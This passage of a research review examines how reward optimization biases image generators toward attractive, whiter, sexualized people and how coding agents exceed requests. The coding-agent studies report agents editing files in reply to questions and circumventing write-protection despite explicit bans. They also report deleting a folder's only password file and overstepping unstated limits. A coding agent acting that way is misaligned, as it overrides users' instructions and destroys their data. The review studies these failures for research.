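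Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a picture highly may have led them to rate the face as more attractive. The more attractive celebrities may also have had better photographers. None of the real photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but they could have had other flaws.

Public leaderboards convert choices like these into Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard 10,000 times using their participants' rankings. When they matched less attractive real faces (average attractiveness rating 34.1) against more attractive generated ones (67.9), the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, enough to win roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points.

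The attractiveness gap was 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two aren't symmetric. If the Elo lead changes linearly with that gap, generated faces would lead equally attractive real ones by about 19 Elo points, so attractiveness mattered much more than whether a face was real. But the researchers chose the faces for their attractiveness, and real leaderboards include many prompts without people. They present the result as a vulnerability, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

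### What raises a face's score?

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to alter 100 celebrity photographs, changing one labelled attribute at a time. The 40 attributes included blond hair, a double chin and "attractive". They varied the strength of each edit, which produced 16,000 pictures, and used the reward models to score each one with the caption "a photo of a face".

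"Attractive" correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another scorer trained on human choices (0.49). In ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. This lower figure is consistent with the user study, where the fidelity wording had a weaker effect, because ImageReward's instructions also played down personal taste.

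Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates in either control model, CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are both fine-tuned from CLIP, so the comparison with CLIP suggests that preference training introduced the pattern. The LAION predictor is a less suitable control than the paper implies, because it was also trained on people's ratings.

An edit towards "attractive" may change other attributes. PickScore's scores also rose with "young", and HPSv2.1's fell with "chubby", so these models may be rewarding several features together. Tests on unedited photographs avoid problems caused by the editing model. In two collections of real faces, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with human attractiveness labels. Attractiveness would then account for about 12% of the variation in scores, enough to matter if optimization keeps selecting for it.

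### Prettier faces, even on request for the opposite

Mannering and colleagues then trained two generators on these scores. They used HPSv2.1 to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older general-purpose generator, and PickScore to train a smaller model that draws only celebrity faces. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images and estimated attractiveness with a separate predictor they had trained on human labels. The average estimate rose during training in both generators. Faces also became younger and more often female, and in the celebrity model many faces that a classifier had labelled non-white became white.

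The clearest case of optimization overriding the prompt came from noise optimization with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward. On the PixArt-α generator, 20 steps raised average predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. On SDXL-Turbo, which had initially followed the prompt less well, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The average HPSv2.1 score of PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account and should have penalized the change.

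Part of the rise may reflect a change in who was pictured, since the predictor may score young women higher than other people. In a smaller run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three changed the other way, while nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The predictor agreed with human labels on 81% of the faces held back for testing, so 0.87 is only a rough measure. However, the optimization never used the predictor's score, so it did not directly reward images that exploited the predictor's errors.

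These experiments had no neutral reward for comparison. Changing the noise can change a face whatever the reward is, and some of the gain could have come from repairing badly drawn features.

### Sexualized images

Abdel Magid and colleagues included such a comparison in their audit. They used the same noise search, ReNO, whose update adds a term K to the reward:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (K + λ × R)

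R is the reward, λ is its weight, and K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. K restricts only the length of the noise, taken as one long vector, so the search can still change its direction and turn one person into another. Eyring and colleagues designed ReNO for generators that make a picture in one step, because gradients can become unstable when they pass back through many steps.

The comparison reward, called Incompression, is a fixed formula based on the amount of fine detail in a picture. The main text describes it as rewarding more detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards less. Either way, it isn't derived from human choices, though Abdel Magid and colleagues caution that even a formula like this could favour some visual features over others.

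The prompts in the test of sexualized content described everyday scenes, such as a full-body photo of a woman eating pizza or a Black man riding a bike. An automatic classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and those above "neutral" counted as flagged. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The paper writes these percentage-point differences as percentages.

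Of all the rewards tested, including Incompression, PickScore caused the largest overall increase in content that a classifier labeled inappropriate, so the noise search alone doesn't explain the increase. The share of the visible person that was bare skin below the face also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This second measure doesn't depend on what a classifier labels inappropriate, but a person in beachwear would raise it too.

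PickScore's training data is a likely source of unrequested sexual content. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined samples from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user choices behind PickScore, and found pornography and sexualized pictures of women, some of them generated from prompts that hadn't called for nudity. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports more sexual or otherwise unsafe images after fine-tuning on PickScore than on HPSv2, even for harmless prompts, and attributes the difference to the many explicit prompts in Pick-a-Pic.

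Ordinary preference training may have a much smaller effect, though. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's preference labels, without using PickScore as a reward. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the share of flagged images rose from 4.4% to 5.4%, or to 5.8% with a version of DPO. These results come from a different classifier and don't separate women from men, so they aren't directly comparable with the audit's. But they suggest that 19 points is a poor estimate of a typical training run's effect.

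The audit also optimized more strongly than ReNO's designers recommend, using one reward at a time instead of a mixture and running for 100 steps instead of at most 50. This makes each reward's bias easier to see, but probably also larger than a careful user of ReNO would get.

### Changes in apparent race

For race, the audit needed starting images of people from different groups, generated from prompts that named no group. Generators rarely produce such variety on their own, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for suitable noise. For example, they found noise that produced a Black female doctor, then adjusted it until she appeared with the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", which mentions neither race nor gender. They tried this for 15 occupations, then optimized the noise for each reward.

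The people in these pictures don't exist, so "race" here means the group of real faces each picture most resembles. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. After optimization with HPS or ImageReward, this comparison classified more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Across all non-White groups, the share of images whose classification changed to White was 89.2% after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images initially classified as White nearly always kept that classification.

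The unusual starting noise complicates the result, because if a generator usually draws a White doctor, almost any disturbance might return the picture to that default. To test this, Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the sign of λ so that the search lowered the score. Non-White subjects then mostly kept their original classification, and with HPS and ImageReward, more of the other images were reclassified as Black. A simple return to the default would not depend on the sign of the reward in this way.

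Reward models show a similar bias when they score existing pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of nearly matching images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, which counts against the idea that the models merely associate White faces with compliments. For occupations, scores tended to be higher for the gender that dominates the job in US labour statistics, so some of the bias may come from rewarding what is typical rather than what people find attractive.

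The race classifier relies on CLIP, as HPS and PickScore do, so it may share some of their errors. Lighting could also affect its results. The researchers rejected skin tone as a measure because it changed too much with the lighting, and a preference reward often changes the lighting. The person visibly changes in the example pictures they published, so misclassification can't be the whole explanation, but people would need to label a large sample to confirm figures as high as 89%.

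### Does the direction depend on the reward?

Small one-step generators are convenient for this kind of search, but most image generators use more steps. Developers also usually change a model's weights instead of optimizing the noise for each picture. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a video generator on different image rewards, then prompted them for videos of a person doing one of 42 everyday activities. The prompts specified the person's ethnicity but not their gender.

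The paper reports the balance of men and women as a score from −1 to 1. Converted into shares, the averages are:

| Reward used in training | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| Custom reward favouring men | 98% |
| Custom reward favouring women | 65% |

The two custom rewards are the most informative. Cai and colleagues built both from the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman doing the same thing, and reversed only the labels. One reward raised the share of men and the other lowered it by 25 percentage points. This is strong evidence that preference labels can change who appears in a video when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Automatic classifiers counted the men and women here too, but people checked 400 videos and their gender labels closely matched the classifiers'.

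Preference training has no single effect on gender, since two versions of HPS shifted the generator in opposite directions. The use of different reward models may therefore explain why the two image studies got different results. Mannering and colleagues saw faces become female under HPSv2.1, while Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects into men. The prompts also differed, with the first study using prompts for faces and the second using prompts for people at work.

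Reward optimization can also make the mix of people more balanced. The video model generated men 90% of the time before training, and training with PickScore brought it closer to an even split, although nobody designed PickScore to do this. The paper's ethnicity figures are harder to interpret because some fall below the lowest value its formula allows.

### Attractive defaults without a known reward

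Some of these patterns also appear in finished generators where researchers haven't isolated the effect of a reward. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from two generations of Stable Diffusion. In version 2.1, faces from neutral prompts resembled the model's "unattractive" faces more than its "attractive" ones. In version 3.5 Medium, this reversed for women but not for men, at least when CLIP measured the resemblance.

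In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and another generator, F-Lite. Human raters judged 74% of the people in 1,200 pictures to be in a younger age group, and 86.5% had lighter skin. Mannering and colleagues' review of developers' documentation lists the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 among the models without preference training. The Medium version may differ, but a tendency to generate attractive people by default is weak evidence that a model was trained with a reward.

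How training images are selected is another possible cause, as it is for the "AI look". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that pictures were more likely to score above a high threshold on the LAION aesthetic predictor if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if the captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

### Attractiveness as a goal

Some developers reward attractive faces deliberately. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers used three rewards for making pictures from text, covering how well the picture matches the prompt, general visual quality, and portraits. For the portrait reward, annotators judged facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair. The reward model also checks for errors such as extra fingers.

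Their reason is that general aesthetic training is "insufficient for human-subject generation", where they consider attractiveness and correct anatomy critical. They put the prompt-match reward first because a beautiful picture that doesn't match the request has failed. That reward doesn't measure aesthetics, and it caps the score of a picture that has the wrong objects or the wrong number of them.

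The order describes the design, but training adds the rewards together. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and each picture's result is

w₁ × match + w₂ × quality + w₃ × portrait

Each term is the picture's distance from its group's average, measured in standard deviations, and the weights add up to one. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for match, 0.2 for quality and 0.4 for portrait (invented numbers), and a picture is one standard deviation below average on match, average on quality and 1.5 above average on portrait. Its total is +0.2, so training would make it more likely despite its poorer match. If all the pictures match the prompt equally well, their totals depend only on the other two rewards.

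Xu, Gao and colleagues took several precautions against over-optimization. Training on all 40 steps of image generation led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they trained on a subset, mainly the early steps that determine a picture's overall structure. They also weighted the rewards differently for different kinds of prompts to avoid a single dominant style. But they gave the portrait reward a higher weight on portrait prompts, which makes attractiveness count for more in portraits. Only the prompt-match reward would directly favor a plain or unattractive face when a prompt asks for one, and they report no test of such prompts.

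The report's ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, compare ways of training the reward model, guiding generation and combining separate models. None removes the portrait reward, so they can't show how much it changed the faces. In a public arena, the generator's Elo rating rose by 78 points after reinforcement learning. Mannering and colleagues' simulation suggests that prettier faces may have contributed, but the largest gain was in 3D modelling, where faces are unlikely to be the main reason.

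When optimizing for PickScore makes a woman eating pizza more sexualized, the change raises a score meant to measure something else. The portrait reward was designed to make faces more attractive, so making them so isn't reward hacking, even if the user wanted a plain face.

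## Do coding agents write and do more than they were asked?

In the studies of faces, researchers changed a reward and then examined the pictures, but most research on coding agents starts with finished products. A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. The agent's changes to the code form a patch, which researchers can compare with the patch a human developer wrote for the same problem.

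Agents' patches are usually larger than developers'. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 Python tasks from real software projects. On the tasks it solved, the median model in Goel and colleagues' study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 28 repair systems on the same benchmark, the median system's successful patches contained about 122% more changes than the developers' and had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code.

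The figure of 2.33 includes the tests that agents add but not the ones developers wrote, because the benchmark stores developers' tests separately and Goel and colleagues compared each agent's whole patch with the developer's source changes alone. Test files account for 60% of the lines the agents changed. Without them, the median ratio falls to 1.09. Without documentation and comments as well, it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

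### Undoing a patch one piece at a time

A short patch can still contain needless code, so Goel and colleagues also used the removal test introduced earlier, in which a unit of a patch is needed if undoing it makes one of the task's tests fail. They applied it to developers' patches and to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and the rest from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

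A unit is a continuous block of changed lines, and a new file counts as one unit. To find out where each unit came from, the researchers replayed the agent's edits in order and recorded which step last wrote or deleted each line. They then labelled that step as debugging, writing the fix, revising it or cleaning up.

The score for a patch is

necessity = needed units / all units

They illustrate the method with an invented patch. A function called parse_date should return nothing when it receives empty text, but it raises an error instead. An agent submits four changes:

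| Unit | Step that wrote it | Tests after undoing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input's type | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| Message written to a log | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix itself | Fixing | Fail | Needed |
| New name for a variable | Revising | Pass | Unneeded |

The patch's necessity is 1/4, or 0.25. It would reach 1 only if undoing any single unit made a test fail.

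### What the extra edits contain

This method can't be used to determine whether the tests that agents write were needed, because the benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so undoing an agent's test never changes the result. Goel and colleagues therefore count all test edits as extra, along with every other unit that proved unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting.

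The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

About 11% of the code units in an average agent patch were unneeded (average necessity 0.887), compared with about 14% in an average developer patch on the same benchmark (0.864). Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

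These averages understate how much unneeded code both groups write. Half of the developer patches contain only one code unit, and such a patch automatically scores 1 because undoing that unit brings the bug back. When each group's code units are pooled, roughly a quarter of the agents' units were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'. The agents still do slightly better, but the typical multi-part patch contains more unneeded code than "11%" suggests.

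In code, agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded units (3.9%) while debugging, compared with 83% while writing the fix and 11% during revisions. Goel and colleagues had expected much of the unneeded material to be left over from debugging, such as temporary messages and experiments that the agent forgot to remove. A language model labelled most of the steps, and nobody checked its labels by hand. A second model gave the same label in 84% of a sample of 10,000. A unit that began as a debugging experiment and later became part of the fix counts as part of the fix. Even so, debugging could be the main source only if the errors in the labels were very large.

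The amount of unneeded code depended more on the model than on its skill at solving tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, necessity was almost uncorrelated with the share of tasks solved (−0.10).

The results differed on DeepSWE, where the tasks require new features and the patches have about six times as many units. Code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. Average necessity was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, so about a fifth of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (a correlation of −0.59 between success and necessity). The reassuring results from SWE-bench Verified may therefore apply mainly to fairly small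 repairs.

### Why a stricter check favours developers

A unit can matter even if no test needs it, so Goel and colleagues examined the apparently unneeded units further. They had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran each script on three versions of the program: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the unit, and the developer's patch. Removing the unit changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by altering whether an unusual input raised an error.

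The stricter check counts a unit as needed if the developer's version behaves like the full patch rather than like the patch without the unit. It reclassified as needed 35% of the agents' apparently unneeded units and 84% of the developers'. Average necessity rose from 0.887 to 0.925 for agents and from 0.864 to 0.970 for developers, so agents went from 2.3 percentage points above developers to 4.5 points below them.

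The comparison reverses largely because the check treats the two groups differently. An agent's unit has to match what the developer chose to do, which a developer's own unit does automatically. The developer's unit therefore counts as needed whenever removing it changes anything the scripts can detect. When Goel and colleagues applied the same rule to both groups, counting a unit as needed if removing it changed behaviour in any way, agents led again by 0.8 points.

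In the stricter check, for 45% of the agents' apparently unneeded units, the developer's program behaved like the agent's patch with that unit removed. In these cases, the agent had changed the program's behavior in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required. Some of these changes may be improvements, but a reviewer can't assume they are harmless. The comparison with developers is less conclusive because its direction depends on whether the developer's solution defines what the task needed.

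### Repairs to a single function

Models look much worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the smallest repair is known. The 400 Python functions averaged about ten lines and had one or two planted bugs each. Half of the bugs needed a change to just one token, a single name, number or symbol. For each repair that passed the tests, they calculated

excess = share of the function the model changed − share the smallest repair changes

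Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the average excess was 0.195, so a typical successful repair changed about an extra fifth of the function. Models that were good at fixing bugs still made unneeded edits. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Models also made their largest unneeded edits, an average excess of 0.353, when fixing a wrong boundary in code that takes part of a list, even though they repaired 87% of these bugs.

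Among the 530 successful repairs with the biggest rewrites (an excess of at least 0.5), 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of correcting the existing code, and some did both. About a third changed what the function returned or what else it affected, and 24% added features such as plotting. A language model assigned these categories, but a person who audited 100 large repairs judged that 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

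Differences between the studies could explain why agents seem restrained in whole projects and excessive in single functions. Zhu and colleagues compare models with the smallest known repair, whereas Goel and colleagues compare them with developers, who also write more than the tests require. The prompt Zhu and colleagues used may also have encouraged rewriting. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could take "complete" as a request to add missing checks.

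The removal test also misses some over-editing. If an agent rewrites a whole function in one block, the fix and the surplus code form a single unit. Undoing it brings the bug back, so the whole block counts as needed. A 60-line rewrite that fixes a one-line bug could therefore get a perfect necessity score. But such rewrites would raise the number of changed lines, and agents on SWE-bench Verified changed no more code than developers did. The contrast between the two settings is probably partly real, though no experiment here gives the same models the same bugs in both.

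### Actions beyond the request

An agent can also exceed a request by doing something the user didn't ask for, even if every line it writes is necessary. *Wink*, a paper by researchers at Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), measured how often this happens in everyday work by using a language model to classify about 42,800 sessions from the company's own developers. In 6.62% of them, the agent had made changes the user hadn't requested or edited unrelated files. The rate was 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

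These figures are approximate. The researchers required their classifiers to be correct for at least 80% of the sessions they flagged, so up to one in five flagged sessions could be a false alarm. But they also put some cases of excessive editing in a separate category for failing to follow instructions, which covered 16% of sessions. The 6.62% rate is still the best guide here to ordinary use, because the other studies used situations where an agent is likely to overstep.

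Coding agents sometimes change files when the user has only asked questions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's place, asking questions like "why is this slow?" and never requesting a change. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek made the change and then reported that it was fully feasible.

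Lim and Neo counted edits to notes and comments as well as to working code. A person who checked ten of the automatic verdicts disagreed with three, each time because the edit hadn't affected how the program ran. Weighting those ten to represent all the sessions suggests that the checker would consider the edits material in about 55% of the flagged cases. Ten verdicts are too few to correct the figure precisely, but 31% is probably too high as an estimate of how often Kimi K3 changed a working program in reply to a question.

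In the same study, the agent had to change a write-protected file, and all three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. They might have been innocently trying to repair a broken setting. When the project's instructions explicitly banned editing protected files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions, clearly overriding the instructions.

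### Extra files and altered descriptions

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents narrower jobs, such as filling in one function or moving it to another file, in code from 115 real projects. On tasks that required new code, agents created unrequested files in 0% to 10.3% of runs. Qwen-Coder-30B in the OpenHands harness had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had a rate of 4.7%.

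Changes to existing text were more common. Each function came with a written description, and the agent only had to supply the code beneath it. GPT-5 altered the description in 59.3% of runs in OpenHands and 50.5% in smolagents, another harness. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code altered it in 2.2% of runs.

Some violations in this benchmark come from misunderstanding the task rather than adding to it. When the task was to delete, add or move files, GPT-5 in smolagents deleted something it shouldn't have in 24% of runs. Some of those tasks required the agent to find and delete a file that didn't belong in its folder, so an agent could commit a violation just by picking the wrong file.

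### Rewriting code that is already sound

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when there is nothing useful left to do. They chose 60 small, clean Java programs and asked five models to refactor each program ten times in a row, meaning to improve the code's structure without changing what it does. A language model playing an inexperienced developer made the requests and never named a specific problem. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

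Most of the measured improvement in quality came in the first turn, but on the 50 shortest programs, the models changed 8 to 31 times the original program's length before they first stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but then resumed and changed another 6.7 times the program's length. On ten larger student projects, the models changed 0.47 to 0.88 times the project's length before they first stopped.

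Jiang and colleagues also report that agents contradicted themselves by editing code in the same turn that they declared it finished. On the student projects, they put the rate for Opus 4.8 at 71.7% of the turns with such a declaration. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers found declarations by searching for phrases, and they had tuned the search to detect turns without edits. By that standard, the turns they count as contradictions are search errors. An agent that makes a last edit and then writes that the code is now in good shape could match the search without contradicting itself.

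A more basic problem is that the user asked for every round of refactoring, so these edits are hard to call unrequested. Jiang and colleagues argue that a good agent would object when further changes no longer help, and the wasted work supports their argument. But their experiment measures a failure to refuse a pointless request, and they describe its simulated user as "semi-adversarial". An agent that rewrites code in reply to a question goes beyond the request more directly.

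### When the prompt leaves out the limits

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied potentially more harmful actions in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

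The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios. One included a section stating what the agent had permission to do, and the other left it out. Everything else stayed the same. They then ran three models in Claude Code and counted the scenarios in which the agent took at least one action outside its permission:

| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits left out |
|---|---|---|
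| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 scenarios) was therefore measured on GLM-4.6, another company's model running in Anthropic's harness. For all three models, the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. The models rarely overrode stated limits and overstepped mostly when they had to infer the limits themselves.

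The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 500 scenarios that varied the wording, the clutter in the folder and other details at the same time. There, stating the limits less clearly changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. In a repeat of the smaller test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the limits fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. The researchers accept that the larger benchmark is the better guide to average behaviour.

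In that benchmark, the harness made a bigger difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. The benchmark used automatic rules to flag violations. In a sample of 50 runs, a person rejected about a quarter of the flagged violations, all of them in one type of scenario. That error is too small to explain the 25-fold difference between Claude Code and OpenHands.

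### Did reward training cause it?

Sonnet 4.6 had the same weights in all four harnesses, so its training can't account for the difference between 1.1% and 27.7%. Training may have given the model a tendency to overstep, but the harness largely determined whether it acted on that tendency. Unneeded code depends less on the harness. When Goel and colleagues ran three models on the same tasks in Claude Code and Copilot CLI, average necessity differed by no more than 0.016 between the two harnesses. Training is therefore a more plausible cause of unneeded code than of unrequested actions.

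Jiang and colleagues argue most directly that reward training causes needless edits, but their argument relies on an analogy with sycophancy. They say sycophancy belongs to the model and not to a particular prompt, so it should carry over when the same model edits code. That is reasonable, but they didn't compare a model before and after training or check whether any reward model gives needless edits a higher score. The analogy may also fail, because people who enjoy agreement in a conversation may still dislike a patch that rewrites their program.

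According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot AI offers another explanation for Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness", speculating that it comes from training on long tasks. An agent that has to finish a long job alone can't stop at every ambiguity, so this training could plausibly teach it to act before asking. Lim and Neo confirm that Kimi K3 is unusually quick to act on questions, but they didn't test what causes this.

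Luo and colleagues attribute large patches to the design of the repair systems, especially repeated refinement and the amount of surrounding code the model receives. Goel and colleagues' evidence only partly supports this. Just 11% of the unneeded code came from revisions, and code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first attempt (29% versus 25%). Repeated refinement could still add tests and documentation, which make up most of the extra material.

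Goel and colleagues recommend changes to training partly because they decided in advance to look for causes there if debugging produced less than 15% of the unneeded material. Debugging produced 3.9% of the unneeded code but 25.7% of the unneeded material when they included tests, and they acknowledge that their conclusion depends on counting only code. Even if only code is counted, agents could have learned to write surplus code into the fix from imitation rather than reward. Goel and colleagues propose removing unneeded code from example runs before supervised fine-tuning, a remedy aimed at imitation.

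Of these researchers, only Zhu and colleagues varied the reward. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning to repair planted bugs. Its successful repairs had an average excess of 0.189 when the reward depended only on passing the tests, and 0.050 when the reward also penalized large edits. Slightly more repairs passed with the penalty. A reward that ignores patch size therefore leaves a lot of over-editing that penalizing large edits would remove.

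That comparison doesn't show that rewarding correctness made the patches grow. Another run gives a rough estimate of the untrained model's excess. It used the reward with the penalty but trained only a very small set of added weights, and it ended with an excess of 0.166. The penalty presumably didn't increase the excess, so the untrained model's was probably at least that high. If so, training on tests alone raised the excess by at most about 0.02, and may have lowered it.

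A small change is also what the formula for the optimum predicts. When every passing patch earns the same reward and every failing patch earns nothing, strong optimization simply removes the failures. The odds of a long patch can then grow by no more than

pass rate of long patches / pass rate of short patches

If long patches pass 60% of the time and short ones 50% (invented numbers), the odds that the agent writes a long patch rise by a factor of at most 1.2. A preference for formatting can have a far greater effect. The limit is higher on very hard tasks, where the odds can rise tenfold if long patches pass 10% of the time and short ones 1%. Real training can also exceed these limits.

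Whether reward for passing tests encourages surplus code therefore depends on whether surplus code helps a patch pass. It apparently didn't help in the small functions Zhu and colleagues studied, since asking the models to preserve the original code made their patches smaller and slightly more successful. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, the models that solved more also left more unneeded code. This pattern would fit a reward that favours thorough, defensive patches on hard problems, but the models differ in many other ways, and the rewards used to train most commercial agents aren't public.

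Training with the edit-penalty reward cut the small model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060 on real Java bugs that were not part of the training, and left its success rate almost unchanged. This direct before-and-after comparison is good evidence that reward training can reduce how much code a model rewrites. The evidence that ordinary reward training increases over-editing is still indirect.

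## Do users want the additions, or do ratings mistake them for quality?

Few programmers want a larger patch for its own sake, so a penalty on extra edits is easy to defend. Chat answers are a harder case, because people comparing two answers often choose the fuller or better formatted one. If that answer serves them better, training towards it gives users what they want. But they may choose it because it looks better at a glance and later find such answers tiresome to read every day.

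### The case for trusting the votes

People who make short requests often want detailed answers. Someone who types "weekend in Lisbon" has specified almost nothing but probably wants more than a sentence. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on users' choices between answers. In the company's chat application, users occasionally see a second answer from another model and choose between the two without knowing which model wrote which. The conversation continues from the answer they choose, so they have a reason to pick one they can use. When one answer was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other, it won about 67% of the time and the shorter one won about 20%. The rest were ties.

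People also prefer formatted answers when length is equal. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for recurring differences between the paired answers, then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. On the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. This fits the earlier finding that people and reward models both chose the structured version of an answer about nine times in ten.

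People also don't reward every addition. In Community Alignment, annotators noticed and disliked an emphasis on sustainability. Answers that had it did 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts.

### What a vote can miss

Cai and Li also warn that users have little reason to vote carefully. In their model, a user's chance of choosing answer A is

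1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of people who would choose A if they paid attention, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 70% and η is 0.5, the user chooses A 60% of the time. Random clicking therefore weakens an existing preference but can't create a preference for long answers. Skimming could create one, because a reader sees length and headings immediately but may miss an error in the fourth paragraph.

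In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A rater can see at once that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but may have to check a statement to find out that it is false.

People notice some errors only when they act on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when they seem to have acted on it, for example when a booking confirmation arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. Their trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and they cited reasons such as having checked other sources. The study is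 better evidence that delayed ratings are practical than that they differ from immediate ones, because with eight people and six rated qualities, the change could easily be chance. The study also didn't link the changes to length or formatting.

A vote on one pair of answers also can't measure the accumulated burden of reading long answers every day. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks.

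AI judges can miss what a user wants even when the user has explained it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had improved with and without the user's feedback. The versions written without feedback fixed the user's complaint less often, but an AI judge preferred them in most settings.

### Holding style constant

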